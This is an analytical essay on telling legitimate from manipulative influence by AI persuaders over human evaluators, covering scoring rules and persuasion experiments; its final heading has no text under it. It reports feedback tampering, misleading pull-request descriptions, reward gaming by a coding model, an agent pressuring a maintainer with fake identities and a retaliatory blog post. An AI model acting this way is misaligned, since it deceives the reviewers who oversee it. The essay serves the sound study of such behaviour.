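# Accuracy and Informed Judgment as Tests of Legitimate Persuasion

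## Evaluators, persuaders and two tests of legitimate influence

People guide many AI systems by judging their work. They rate answers, accept or reject code, or pick the better of two drafts, and developers use those judgments to decide what the system should do more of. A system can earn a better judgment by doing better work or by changing the judge's mind, whether with an honest explanation or a misleading one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have no agreed way to tell honest explanations from misleading ones.

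The *evaluator* is the person or model whose judgment is used to reward, approve or guide an AI system. The *persuader* is the human or AI whose communication changes that judgment. Two candidate tests of legitimate influence assess the judgment that results. Under the *accuracy test*, influence is legitimate if it brings the evaluator's judgment closer to the truth. Under the *informed-judgment test*, it is legitimate if it moves the evaluator toward what a fully informed evaluator would conclude.

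### One patch and three explanations

An online shop's program charges customers' cards and tries again when a charge fails because the network drops. An AI coding agent proposes a code change that speeds up the retries, partly by deleting a check against charging the same customer twice. The reviewer notices the missing check and is about to reject the change. The agent then explains that the check was redundant because the payment company refuses duplicate charges, and the reviewer changes her mind and approves.

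The agent gets the same approval whether its explanation is correct, false, or true but selective. If the explanation is correct, the payment company refuses every duplicate and the patch is sound. If it is false, some customers will pay twice. In the selective case, the agent accurately reports that it sent a thousand duplicates within a few minutes and that the payment company refused them all. It leaves out that the company refuses duplicates only for 24 hours and that the shop's program sometimes waits three days before retrying, so the patch is unsafe even though every sentence in the explanation is true.

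Coding agents sometimes produce false or selective explanations. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored the descriptions that five agents attached to 23,247 pull requests (code changes submitted for review). In 406 of them, or 1.7%, the description matched the code badly. This figure is rough, since the automatic score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample two of the researchers checked by hand. Of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions that the team sorted by type, 45.4% claimed changes the agent had not made and 22.0% understated how much it had changed.

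*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they require more evidence for AI-written code changes than for human-written ones. When asked what would be enough for approval, 55.2% named their own reasoning through the critical cases if an AI had written the code, compared with 28.5% if a person had. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a fluent explanation alone is often not enough to win a reviewer's approval.

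### Reward from human judgment

In reinforcement learning, a developer assigns a number, the reward, to an agent's behavior, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more common. When no program can score the work, the reward comes from people. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a commercial case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They turn real users' responses into rewards for Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

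Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Both tricks exploited gaps in the scoring, and neither required changing a user's mind. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish such gaming from *tampering*, in which the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward. The relevant kind here is *feedback tampering*, in which the agent gains reward by corrupting the evaluator's judgment instead of doing the intended task.

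In their notation, $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force, and $\Theta_*$ is the one the designer intended. The agent receives $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, while the designer cares about $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. In a toy example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the reward function, and stepping on certain other squares flips the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent does best by stepping on those squares until rocks and diamonds both have a reward of +1, then collecting both. Like those squares, the reviewer of the card patch is a part of the world that sets the reward and that the agent can reach.

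*REALab* (2020), which presents a simulated environment for studying tampering, starts from the premise that an agent can influence any feedback mechanism, so redesigning the mechanism cannot remove that influence entirely. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that standard training on human ratings may push a language model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

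### Why a ban on influence fails

A developer might respond by penalizing any change in the evaluator's mind. To study this approach, Carroll and colleagues compare an agent's policy with an *inaction policy* that always does nothing. They count the agent as influencing a person if the person's preferences, beliefs or emotions would develop differently than under inaction. When they add a ban on such influence to the agent's objective, doing nothing becomes the only optimal policy in most of their examples. Under the ban, a reviewer would reject a sound card patch because nobody could explain why the check was redundant. The ban would also rule out teaching, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be most of an educational assistant's value.

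They also propose a milder rule, which allows influence if every version of the person that the agent could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of inaction. This rule avoids having to decide which influence is legitimate, but if the possible versions disagree enough, it again allows only inaction.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. They add that measures against manipulation will likely curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. Everitt and colleagues' definition of feedback tampering does not resolve this disagreement, because it assumes the distinction has already been made. They say an agent tampers when it causes certain intended conditions to fail. Under these conditions, the user expects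 the reward function to turn out correct. With a human judge, one such condition is presumably that the agent's explanations do not mislead her, but the two tests are supposed to determine what counts as misleading.

### The accuracy test

Let $y=1$ if the patch is sound and $y=0$ if it is not. The reviewer has a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that it is sound: $p_0$ before the explanation and $p_1$ after it. A scoring rule $L(p,y)$ assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. The influence passes the accuracy test if the penalty falls:

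$$L(p_0,y)-L(p_1,y)>0.$$

Suppose the penalty is the squared error $(p-y)^2$ and each of the three explanations raises the reviewer's probability that the patch is safe from 0.3 to 0.8. With the correct explanation, the patch is safe, so her penalty drops from 0.49 to 0.04 and the influence passes. With the false one, the patch is unsafe, so her penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.64 and the influence fails. The selective one produces the same rise, because the patch is also unsafe and the test depends only on where her probability ends up. If the shop's program never waited more than an hour, the same omission would do no damage and the selective explanation would pass.

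The reviewer's credence just before she reads the explanation may be the wrong baseline for measuring its influence. Left alone, she might have spent ten minutes with the payment company's documentation and reached 0.95 on the sound patch. The explanation took her from 0.3 to 0.8, but if it also stopped her from reading on, it left her worse off than no explanation would have. If influence means a departure from what would have happened anyway, as it does for Carroll and colleagues, then $p_0$ should be the credence she would have reached without the message. Nobody can observe that for a single reviewer, but an experimenter can estimate it with a comparison group that receives no explanation.

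### The informed-judgment test

This test replaces the truth with a person. Let $b$ be the judgment of the *baseline evaluator*, the real or hypothetical evaluator who serves as the standard, here the same reviewer with all the relevant information and time to think it over. Let $d$ measure the distance between two judgments. The influence passes if the distance shrinks:

$$d(p_0,b)-d(p_1,b)>0.$$

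The judgments can be credences, ratings, rankings or verdicts, as long as we can measure how far apart they are.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a related idea. Their "counterfactual" agent pursues the reward function that would have applied if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy designed to influence the user as little as possible. This standard relies on an evaluator whom nobody has manipulated but who may still be ignorant. Without the explanation, the reviewer of the card patch rejects sound code. The baseline evaluator therefore needs to be informed too, but it is then hard to say what she would think if she knew everything relevant.

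The two tests give the same result on a factual question that full information settles. A reviewer who knew the payment company's rules and the shop's retry schedule would know whether the patch could charge anyone twice, so $b=y$. Moving closer to $b$ is then the same as moving closer to the truth, and any penalty that grows with the error yields the same result as the distance.

They can part when full information leaves some uncertainty. Say the reviewer wonders whether the payment company will have an outage next month, and the best-informed credence is 0.2. An explanation that brings her from 0.5 down to 0.2 passes the informed-judgment test. If the outage then happens, her squared penalty has gone up from 0.25 to 0.64 and the explanation fails the accuracy test. But this is bad luck, and it disappears if the penalty is averaged over both outcomes with the informed credence as the probability:

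$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[(p_0-y)^2-(p_1-y)^2\big]=(p_0-b)^2-(p_1-b)^2.$$

Here both sides equal 0.09. Under the squared penalty, the accuracy that an informed evaluator would expect the reviewer to gain equals the reduction in her squared distance from that evaluator. Deeper disagreements between the two tests arise only with a baseline evaluator who is wrong even when informed, or with a question that has no fact to score, such as whether faster retries are worth less readable code.

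### Messages, policies, forecasts and results

Both formulas describe one message to one reviewer. Training adjusts a *policy*, the rule that fixes what the agent writes in every situation, including when it writes nothing. The two can come apart badly. Imagine an agent that reassures the reviewer about every patch, sound or not, and always moves her from 0.3 to 0.8. If a share $q$ of its patches is sound, the average reduction in penalty is

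$$0.45q-0.55(1-q)=q-0.55.$$

With 70% of patches sound, the policy passes the accuracy test by 0.15 on average, although its messages carry no information about which patches are sound. It passes because the reviewer started out too suspicious, and blanket reassurance happens to correct for that. An agent that reassures her only about sound patches, and whose silence leaves her at 0.3, would score 0.315. On any single sound patch, the two agents may write the same words with the same effect, so they differ only in their policies. Both would pass a test that checked only whether accuracy improved, so the size of the improvement matters too.

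The improvement expected in advance can also differ from the actual one. If the agent checks the payment company's documentation carefully and becomes 95% confident that the patch is sound, its explanation has an expected gain of 0.40. However, if the company changed its rules that morning, the actual result is a loss of 0.55. Conversely, an agent might invent a reassurance without checking anything, and the patch might turn out fine, for an actual gain of 0.45. The expected figure is fairer for judging whether the agent acted well on what it knew, but it depends on whose probabilities are used, and an overconfident persuader that supplies its own will pass too easily. Actual results avoid that problem but are noisy, though the noise shrinks as a developer averages over many patches.

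### The process alternative

Neither test depends on the method of persuasion. The main alternative is the *process test*, under which legitimacy depends on whether reasons, deceit or pressure changed the judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation by process, as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models includes a process test, which allows them to change people's beliefs only through "legitimate epistemic actions" such as sharing evidence or giving well-reasoned arguments. The guidance also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. An agent that hid the 24-hour limit to mislead the reviewer would break that rule no matter how long the shop's program waited, but an agent that had never heard of the limit would not, even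 though the reviewer would end up with the same false belief.

Pressure is even harder to assess with a test based on credences. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that used fake identities in July 2026 to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes another agent that responded to the closing of its pull request with a blog post attacking the maintainer. Someone who gives in to such pressure may approve a patch without changing their beliefs, in which case the accuracy test, applied to those beliefs, would detect no influence.

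An agent can also get good information by treating people badly. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, if an agent treats human feedback purely as evidence about a fixed goal, its only motive toward that feedback is to make it more informative. They add that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

Process tests also have problems. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. They note that honest reasoning can still lead to harm when a relevant fact is missing, as when someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen. They also find the line between rational persuasion and manipulation hard to draw in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite sound research on exercise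 and shame the client's body in the same session.

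## Measuring whether a judgment has become more accurate

The examples of the accuracy test so far have penalized the evaluator's credence by its squared error. Forecasters can choose from several other formulas, and the same change in credence can count as an improvement under one respectable formula but not under another.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no question, the squared error $(p-y)^2$ is the *Brier score*. The main alternative, the *logarithmic score*, is the negative logarithm of the credence a person gave to the true answer. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the Brier score to 1950 and the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

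Both extend to questions with several possible answers. If the credences $p_1,\dots,p_n$ add up to 1 and answer $k$ is the true one, the penalties are

$$B=(1-p_k)^2+\sum_{j\neq k}p_j^2,\qquad L=-\ln p_k.$$

On a yes-or-no question, the longer Brier formula counts the same error once for "yes" and once for "no", so it gives twice the squared error. The doubling does not affect whether the penalty went up or down.

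### Why exaggeration must not pay

A scoring rule is *proper* if people expect the lowest penalty by reporting their actual credence, and *strictly proper* if they expect every other report to do worse. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Let $q$ be a reviewer's actual credence that a patch is sound and $p$ the number she reports. She expects a penalty of

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

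Her report has no effect on the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $p=q$. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, scores them this way because an agent cannot improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its beliefs. An agent can, however, increase its trading profit just by betting heavily on near-certain events.

The absolute error $|p-y|$ is an improper penalty, though it looks equally natural. Its expected value is $q+(1-2q)p$, a straight line in $p$, so the lowest point is always at 0 or 1. A reviewer who is 70% confident expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims certainty. Using absolute error in the accuracy test would reward a persuader for making people overconfident. Suppose 70% of an agent's patches are sound and the reviewer rightly gives each one a credence of 0.7. If the agent convinces her that every patch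 is certainly sound, her average absolute error falls from 0.42 to 0.30, while her average squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that the Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally wherever the true probability lies, while the logarithmic score penalizes it more harshly near 0 and 1. If a fault has a 1% chance of occurring and an agent convinces the reviewer that the chance is 0.01%, her expected Brier penalty barely changes, but her expected logarithmic penalty rises by about 0.036, some 180 times as much as it would for an error of the same size around one half. If the fault would charge thousands of customers twice, the logarithmic score seems the better rule.

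### Where proper rules disagree

On a single yes-or-no question with a known answer, the two scores always move in the same direction, because both fall when the credence in the true answer rises. With a third option, they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the card patch has gone live and some customers have paid twice. The reviewer has a credence of 0.5 each in the retry code and the payment company as the cause, and has ruled out customers clicking the button twice. The actual cause is the retry code. After a message from the agent, her credences are 0.45 for the retry code and 0.275 for each of the other explanations.

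| | Credences (true cause first) | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| After the message | 0.45, 0.275, 0.275 | 0.454 | 0.799 |

The message passes the accuracy test under the Brier score but fails it under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score depends only on her credence in the true cause, which fell. The Brier score also depends on how she divides the rest of her credence among the wrong causes. It is lower, meaning more accurate, when she spreads that credence evenly than when she puts it all on one wrong cause.

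Averaging can produce the same conflict even on yes-or-no questions. If an agent raises the reviewer's credence in the truth from 0.5 to 0.9 on one patch and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01 on another, her average squared error falls by 0.035 while her average logarithmic penalty rises by 0.86.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) examined five years of exams in which 1,030 Stanford students assigned probabilities to four possible answers. Quadratic scores, which rank people in the same order as Brier scores, had a rank correlation with logarithmic scores of 0.991 for whole exams but as low as 0.906 on individual questions. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers) compared a much wider family of proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions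 about the forecasters varied greatly depending on the rule. A persuader that passes comfortably under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule will probably pass under the other, but a narrow pass may depend on which rule is used.

The Brier score can also give a result that many people would reject outright. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) considers the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887, which scientists took to refute the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether. The truth, that there is no ether, seemed unlikely at the time. A scientist might have given it a credence of 0.04 and split the rest equally between a stationary ether and an ether that the Earth drags along. After the scientist rules out the stationary ether, the credences become about 0.08 for the truth and 0.92 for the dragged ether. The Brier penalty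 rises from 1.38 to 1.69, although the scientist has learned something true and doubled their credence in the right answer. An agent that honestly eliminated one false explanation of a bug could fail the accuracy test in the same way.

The logarithmic score avoids this, since eliminating a false option and rescaling the others always raises the credence in the true one. But it gives an infinite penalty for a single credence of zero in a true answer, and people do say they are certain when they are wrong. Defenders of the Brier score usually reply to Lewis and colleagues that the scientist could *expect* to become more accurate and was unlucky. Lewis and colleagues find it odd to call learning the result of a famous experiment bad luck. It is odd, but much of the theory depends on the distinction between expected and actual accuracy.

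### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Philosophers use the same formulas to ask what makes a belief good to hold, apart from its practical use. An *epistemic utility function* assigns, for each possible state of the world, a value to a set of credences. In the most common version, which James Joyce set out in 1998, that value is accuracy, so credences are better the closer they are to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

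This approach yields some rules of rationality that people had previously justified with betting arguments. A reviewer who gives credence 0.6 to both "the patch is sound" and "the patch is unsound" has a Brier penalty of 0.52 whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would have a penalty of 0.50 either way, so she could improve her score without knowing anything about the patch. Greaves and Wallace proved in 2006 that, under certain conditions, *conditionalization* is the only method of updating that maximizes expected epistemic utility. People who conditionalize when they learn some evidence adopt the credence they previously had on the supposition that the evidence was true.

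*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) sets out Joyce's later argument that any acceptable measure must be strictly proper. Under an improper measure, someone with coherent credences could expect different credences to be at least as accurate as her own, and so could switch to them without new evidence. But Joyce held that for any coherent credences, there is some body of evidence to which they are the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticized the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. Whether or not it succeeds in general, the accuracy test should use a strictly proper measure, because under an improper one a persuader could seem to help an evaluator just by changing her credences, without giving her any evidence.

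Accuracy in this sense ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Graham Oddie's example is the flag of Suriname, which has one star. A person certain that it has two is closer to the truth than someone split evenly between two and three, but receives a larger Brier penalty, 2 rather than 1.5. If a reviewer is estimating how many customers a bug will affect, the test needs a penalty that depends on the size of the error.

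Alvin Goldman applied the aim of accuracy to communication through *veritism*, the view that social practices should be judged by whether they bring people closer to the truth. The book *Knowledge in a Social World* develops this view at length. In *Social Epistemology* (1999), an article drawn from the book, Goldman rejects agreement as the standard, since a consensus that the earth is flat would be no intellectual achievement. If someone's degree of belief in a claim rises from 0.40 to 0.80, they gain "truth-possession" if the claim is true and lose it if the claim is false. A practice is good if it increases truth-possession on average. This is close to the accuracy test, except that Goldman evaluates practices rather than single messages.

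Bayesian reasoning from evidence whose reliability the reasoner knows is one practice that qualifies. Suppose the agent offers the reviewer a test run that 90% of sound patches pass and 30% of unsound ones pass. Starting from 0.5, her credence that the patch is sound should move to 0.75 after a pass and 0.125 after a failure. If the patch is sound, her credence in the truth will average $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.125=0.6875$, up from 0.5, and the average is the same if it is unsound. Goldman and the statistician Moshe Shaked proved that the reasoner can always expect a gain if her estimates of reliability match the real ones, the evidence bears on the question and she is not already certain. The result extends to testimony, with a speaker in place of the test run.

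Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on probabilistic inference*, objects that reliability is harder to estimate accurately than it seems, and that being likely to end up closer to the truth is less valuable than it sounds. Estimating reliability is a serious problem with AI persuaders, since a new model may be honest in different situations than the last one.

A gain in truth-possession is a fall in absolute error, so truth-possession is also an improper measure of how much accuracy has improved, and it rewards overconfidence. The Brier score avoids this problem, but part of the theorem no longer holds under it. Suppose a reviewer starts with a credence of 0.9 that a patch is sound, and it is. The test run raises her credence to 0.924 on average but doubles her expected squared error, from 0.010 to 0.020, because the occasional false alarm produces a large one.

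### Good's theorem and its accuracy counterpart

The reviewer does not know that the patch is sound, and the test run is still worth having from her point of view. More generally, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, a theorem usually credited to Good's 1967 paper. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey made it in an unpublished note.

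Let $U(a\mid e)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given evidence $e$, and $P(e)$ the credence that $e$ will turn up. The theorem rests on the inequality

$$\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,U(a\mid e)\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a\mid e).$$

Seeing the evidence before choosing has at least as high an expected value as choosing one action for all cases, because the person can still choose that action whatever the evidence shows. Suppose a reviewer values approving a sound patch at 1, approving an unsound one at −2, and rejecting a patch at 0. If her credence that the patch is sound is 0.5, she rejects it. A test run has a 60% chance of a pass, which would raise her credence to 0.75 and make approval worth $0.75-2\times0.25=0.25$ to her. She would still reject the patch after a fail, so having the result before she decides is worth $0.6\times0.25=0.15$.

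In 1997, Oddie proved the counterpart for accuracy, that under any strictly proper measure, a person expects free evidence to leave their credences at least as accurate as before. Running the test lowers the reviewer's expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.156. This is consistent with propriety, under which she expects no other credence to do better than her own. As Pettigrew (2024) explains in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, she is comparing her credence with a plan that leads to different credences in different circumstances. True evidence can still mislead on a given occasion, and the gains outweigh the losses only on average, as calculated from the person's own credences.

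Both theorems assume that the evidence is free and true, and that the possible pieces of evidence form a *partition*, so that exactly one of them is true in any situation. They also assume that the person updates by conditionalization. Good's version adds that the person maximizes expected utility and that learning does not change the facts at stake, an assumption that fails for beliefs that alter the world. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to people with imprecise credences, such as "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6".

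Partition is the assumption that persuaders can most easily break. In an example of Pettigrew's, a handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, each with probability one third. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The owner's statement is always true, but a listener who conditionalizes only on the words will have a credence of one half in teal whatever the color is, and will accept a bet that pays 3 on teal and loses 2 otherwise. That bet loses a third of a unit on average by the original credences. A prosecutor who presents only the incriminating facts can exploit a jury in a similar way.

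One remedy, suggested by Miriam Schoenfield's work, is to conditionalize on having received the evidence instead of on its content. A listener who knows the owner's habits will infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre. With this kind of updating, both theorems hold again, even for false statements. But the evaluator must know what the persuader would say in which circumstances, and a reviewer rarely knows that about a coding agent. Good's theorem therefore gives her a reason to run tests, but only a weak reason to listen to what the agent chooses to tell her.

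### Whose probabilities define "expected"

If a developer scores a persuader before the outcome is known, the expected gain in accuracy depends on whose probabilities the developer uses. Suppose an explanation raises a reviewer's credence that a patch is sound from 0.3 to 0.8. Under the Brier score, the expected gain is 0.40 if the developer uses the credence of an agent that is 95% confident the patch is sound, but only 0.15 if the developer uses the share of patches that are sound, 70%. If the developer uses the reviewer's original credence of 0.3, the result is an expected loss of 0.25.

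The reviewer's own credences are poorly suited to judging a particular shift. Because the score is strictly proper, any specific change of mind is a loss when evaluated by those credences, even if the change is justified. They work better for judging a policy of listening, where she can consider what the agent would say in each case, but if she misjudges the agent's honesty, she will also misjudge the policy. When a developer can measure frequencies, these are a better basis than her credences or those of an overconfident agent. For example, the developer could check how often patches that later failed came with a certain kind of explanation. Such frequencies are reliable only to the extent that the past patches resemble the present one.

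### Which questions count

An explanation usually affects several beliefs at once. Suppose the agent's message raises the reviewer's credence that the patch makes retries faster, which is true, from 0.5 to 0.9. It also raises her credence that the patch is safe, which is false, from 0.3 to 0.5. Her squared error falls by 0.24 on speed and rises by 0.16 on safety. The message passes the accuracy test if the two beliefs are weighted equally, but fails if safety gets more than 60% of the weight.

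Proper scores can give some questions more weight than others. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who cares more about the fundamental nature of reality than about the number of blades of grass on a neighbor's lawn, and weights the two accordingly. But the formula doesn't determine the weights. If an agent can influence which questions go into the average, it can offset one dangerous falsehood with a lot of accurate trivia, so the developer needs to fix the list of questions before the agent writes anything.

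Weights cause more trouble when the importance of a question depends on its answer. A false belief that a patch is safe does more harm than a false belief that it is unsafe, and a developer might want to multiply the squared error by $w$ whenever the patch turns out unsound. Ben Levinstein has shown that weights which vary with the state of the world destroy propriety. Here the reviewer would minimize her expected penalty by reporting

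$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)},$$

so with $w=4$ and an actual credence of 0.8, her best report is 0.5. A persuader under this rule would do well to make her too cautious. The greater harm of approving a bad patch belongs in the scoring of her decision.

### Credences or decisions

The reviewer in the example above, who loses 2 by approving an unsound patch and gains 1 by approving a sound one, should approve a patch only if her credence that it is sound is above two thirds. If an explanation raises her credence in a sound patch from 0.3 to 0.6, her squared error falls by 0.33, but she still rejects the patch. If an explanation raises her credence in an unsound patch from 0.64 to 0.68, her squared error rises by only 0.053, but she now approves the patch and loses 2.

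With more than two options, a forecast that favors a wrong option can score better than one that favors the right option. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) compares two forecasts over three options using the Brier penalty, where lower is better. The first has credences of 0.51 in a wrong option and 0.49 in the true one, and its penalty is 0.520. The second favors the true option but has a penalty of 0.653, for example with credences of 0.34 in the true option and 0.33 in each of the others. The logarithmic score has the same problem. Adding a fixed penalty for every wrong choice corrects the ranking, and for the Brier score with three options, any amount above one sixth is enough. Larger penalties make the score depend more on whether the choice was wrong and less on the credences.

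The link between credences and decisions also helps with choosing between the two scores. Levinstein, building on work by Mark Schervish, treats a proper score as an average of losses across the decisions a person might face. Let $t$ be the credence at which someone would act on a claim. If the claim is true and their credence is $p$, they wrongly fail to act in every decision where $t$ is above $p$. With a loss of $1-t$ for each such failure,

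$$(1-p)^2=\int_p^1 2\,(1-t)\,dt,\qquad -\ln p=\int_p^1\frac{1}{t(1-t)}\,(1-t)\,dt.$$

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which apply when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. A developer who knows which decisions the evaluator will face could weight the thresholds to match.

Scoring the reviewer's approval and ignoring her credence is natural if she will only decide whether to approve this one patch. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, because every credence on the same side of two thirds gets the same penalty. An agent could raise her credence that an unsound patch is sound from 0.7 to 0.99 without increasing the penalty, and she might then skip the monitoring that would have caught the double charges. However, scoring approvals does detect a reviewer who gives in to pressure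 and accepts a patch she still believes is unsafe.

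## Experiments on AI persuasion where the right answer is known

The accuracy test requires knowing the truth, and a developer who sees a reviewer change her mind about a patch usually doesn't know yet whether her new view is right. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers, telling a persuader which answer to argue for, and counting how often people end up with the right one.

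Several research groups have tested AI persuaders on questions with known answers. Their results bear on a common hope in AI oversight, that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. If this *truth advantage* were large, an agent that learned to persuade people would usually make them more accurate, and a reviewer's approval would be good evidence that a patch was sound.

### A quiz with honest and dishonest helpers

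Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Each question had two options and concerned trivia, illusions or forecasts. A control group of 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the quiz, and 354 chatted with a human who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

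| Persuader and assigned answer | Gave the assigned answer | Answered correctly | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude, right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Claude, wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Human, wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. Much of the gap between its success rates, 88.6% for right answers and 45.7% for wrong ones, reflects what people already believed. People working alone got 70.2% right, so a persuader who said nothing would have "succeeded" about 70% of the time when assigned the right answer and 30% of the time when assigned the wrong one.

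Compared with working alone, people lost more accuracy when Claude argued for a wrong answer than they gained when it argued for the right one. This comparison depends on the measure. When Claude argued for the right answer, compliance and accuracy should both count correct answers, but Liu and colleagues report a compliance rate six points higher than the accuracy rate. Using compliance would put the gain at about 18 points instead of 12.

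There were also more correct answers to spoil than wrong answers to correct, since only 29.8% of the control group's answers were wrong. The gain of 12.2 points means that Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers, and the loss of 15.1 points means that it spoiled about 22% of the correct ones. By this measure, Claude was nearly twice as effective when it argued for the correct answer.

That was still not enough to make people more accurate overall. Let $a$ be the share of people who would be right on their own, $t$ the share of wrong answers that a truthful persuader corrects, and $f$ the share of right answers that a deceptive persuader spoils. If the persuader argues for the right answer on a share $s$ of questions, accuracy changes by

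$$s(1-a)\,t-(1-s)\,a f.$$

When the persuader is right half the time, this is positive only if $t/f$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. In the quiz, the truth advantage, $t/f$, therefore had to exceed about 2.4. Claude's was 1.9, so it lowered average accuracy by about 1.5 points, while the human persuaders' gains and losses canceled out. Claude would have had to argue for the right answer on more than 55% of questions to raise average accuracy. The more accurate people already are on a question, the larger the truth advantage has to be.

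A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 used a somewhat different set of questions, including some on finance and conspiracy theories. Arguments for the right answer raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, and arguments for a wrong answer lowered it to 57.8%. At these rates, about 68% of the arguments would have to favor the right answer for average accuracy to break even.

People became warier of Claude during the quiz. Its success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, with no clear decline when it argued for right ones. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude was arguing against, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders had no such decline. Both AI models are several generations old.

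### When the truth is easier to argue for

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measures the truth advantage more directly. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

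In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the person was very unsure of, and the adviser always disagreed with them. GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of people when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's accuracy was 51% before these conversations and 47% after. In the fourth experiment, people were about 90% confident at the start, and GPT-5 persuaded 78% with true answers and 63% with false ones. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%.

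Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the person. The adviser succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. This gap grew with the person's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. Confidence mainly protected people who were right. Their estimated chance of being talked out of their answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%, while for people who were wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%. A likely reason is that confident people who are right often know something they can check the argument against.

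This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds, the truth advantage is weakest when people most need advice. For example, a reviewer who has no idea whether a payment company refuses duplicate charges would be about as easy to convince of the false answer as of the true one.

Some of the truth advantage may also come from models arguing badly for falsehoods. Across the experiments, AI advisers abandoned their assigned answer in 8.0% of conversations where it was false, but in only one of 1,467 where it was true. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. Such concessions occurred in 12 of the 677 pooled conversations, so they are unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But any part of it that comes from models failing to defend falsehoods could disappear as they get better at following instructions.

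### Conspiracy theories and political claims

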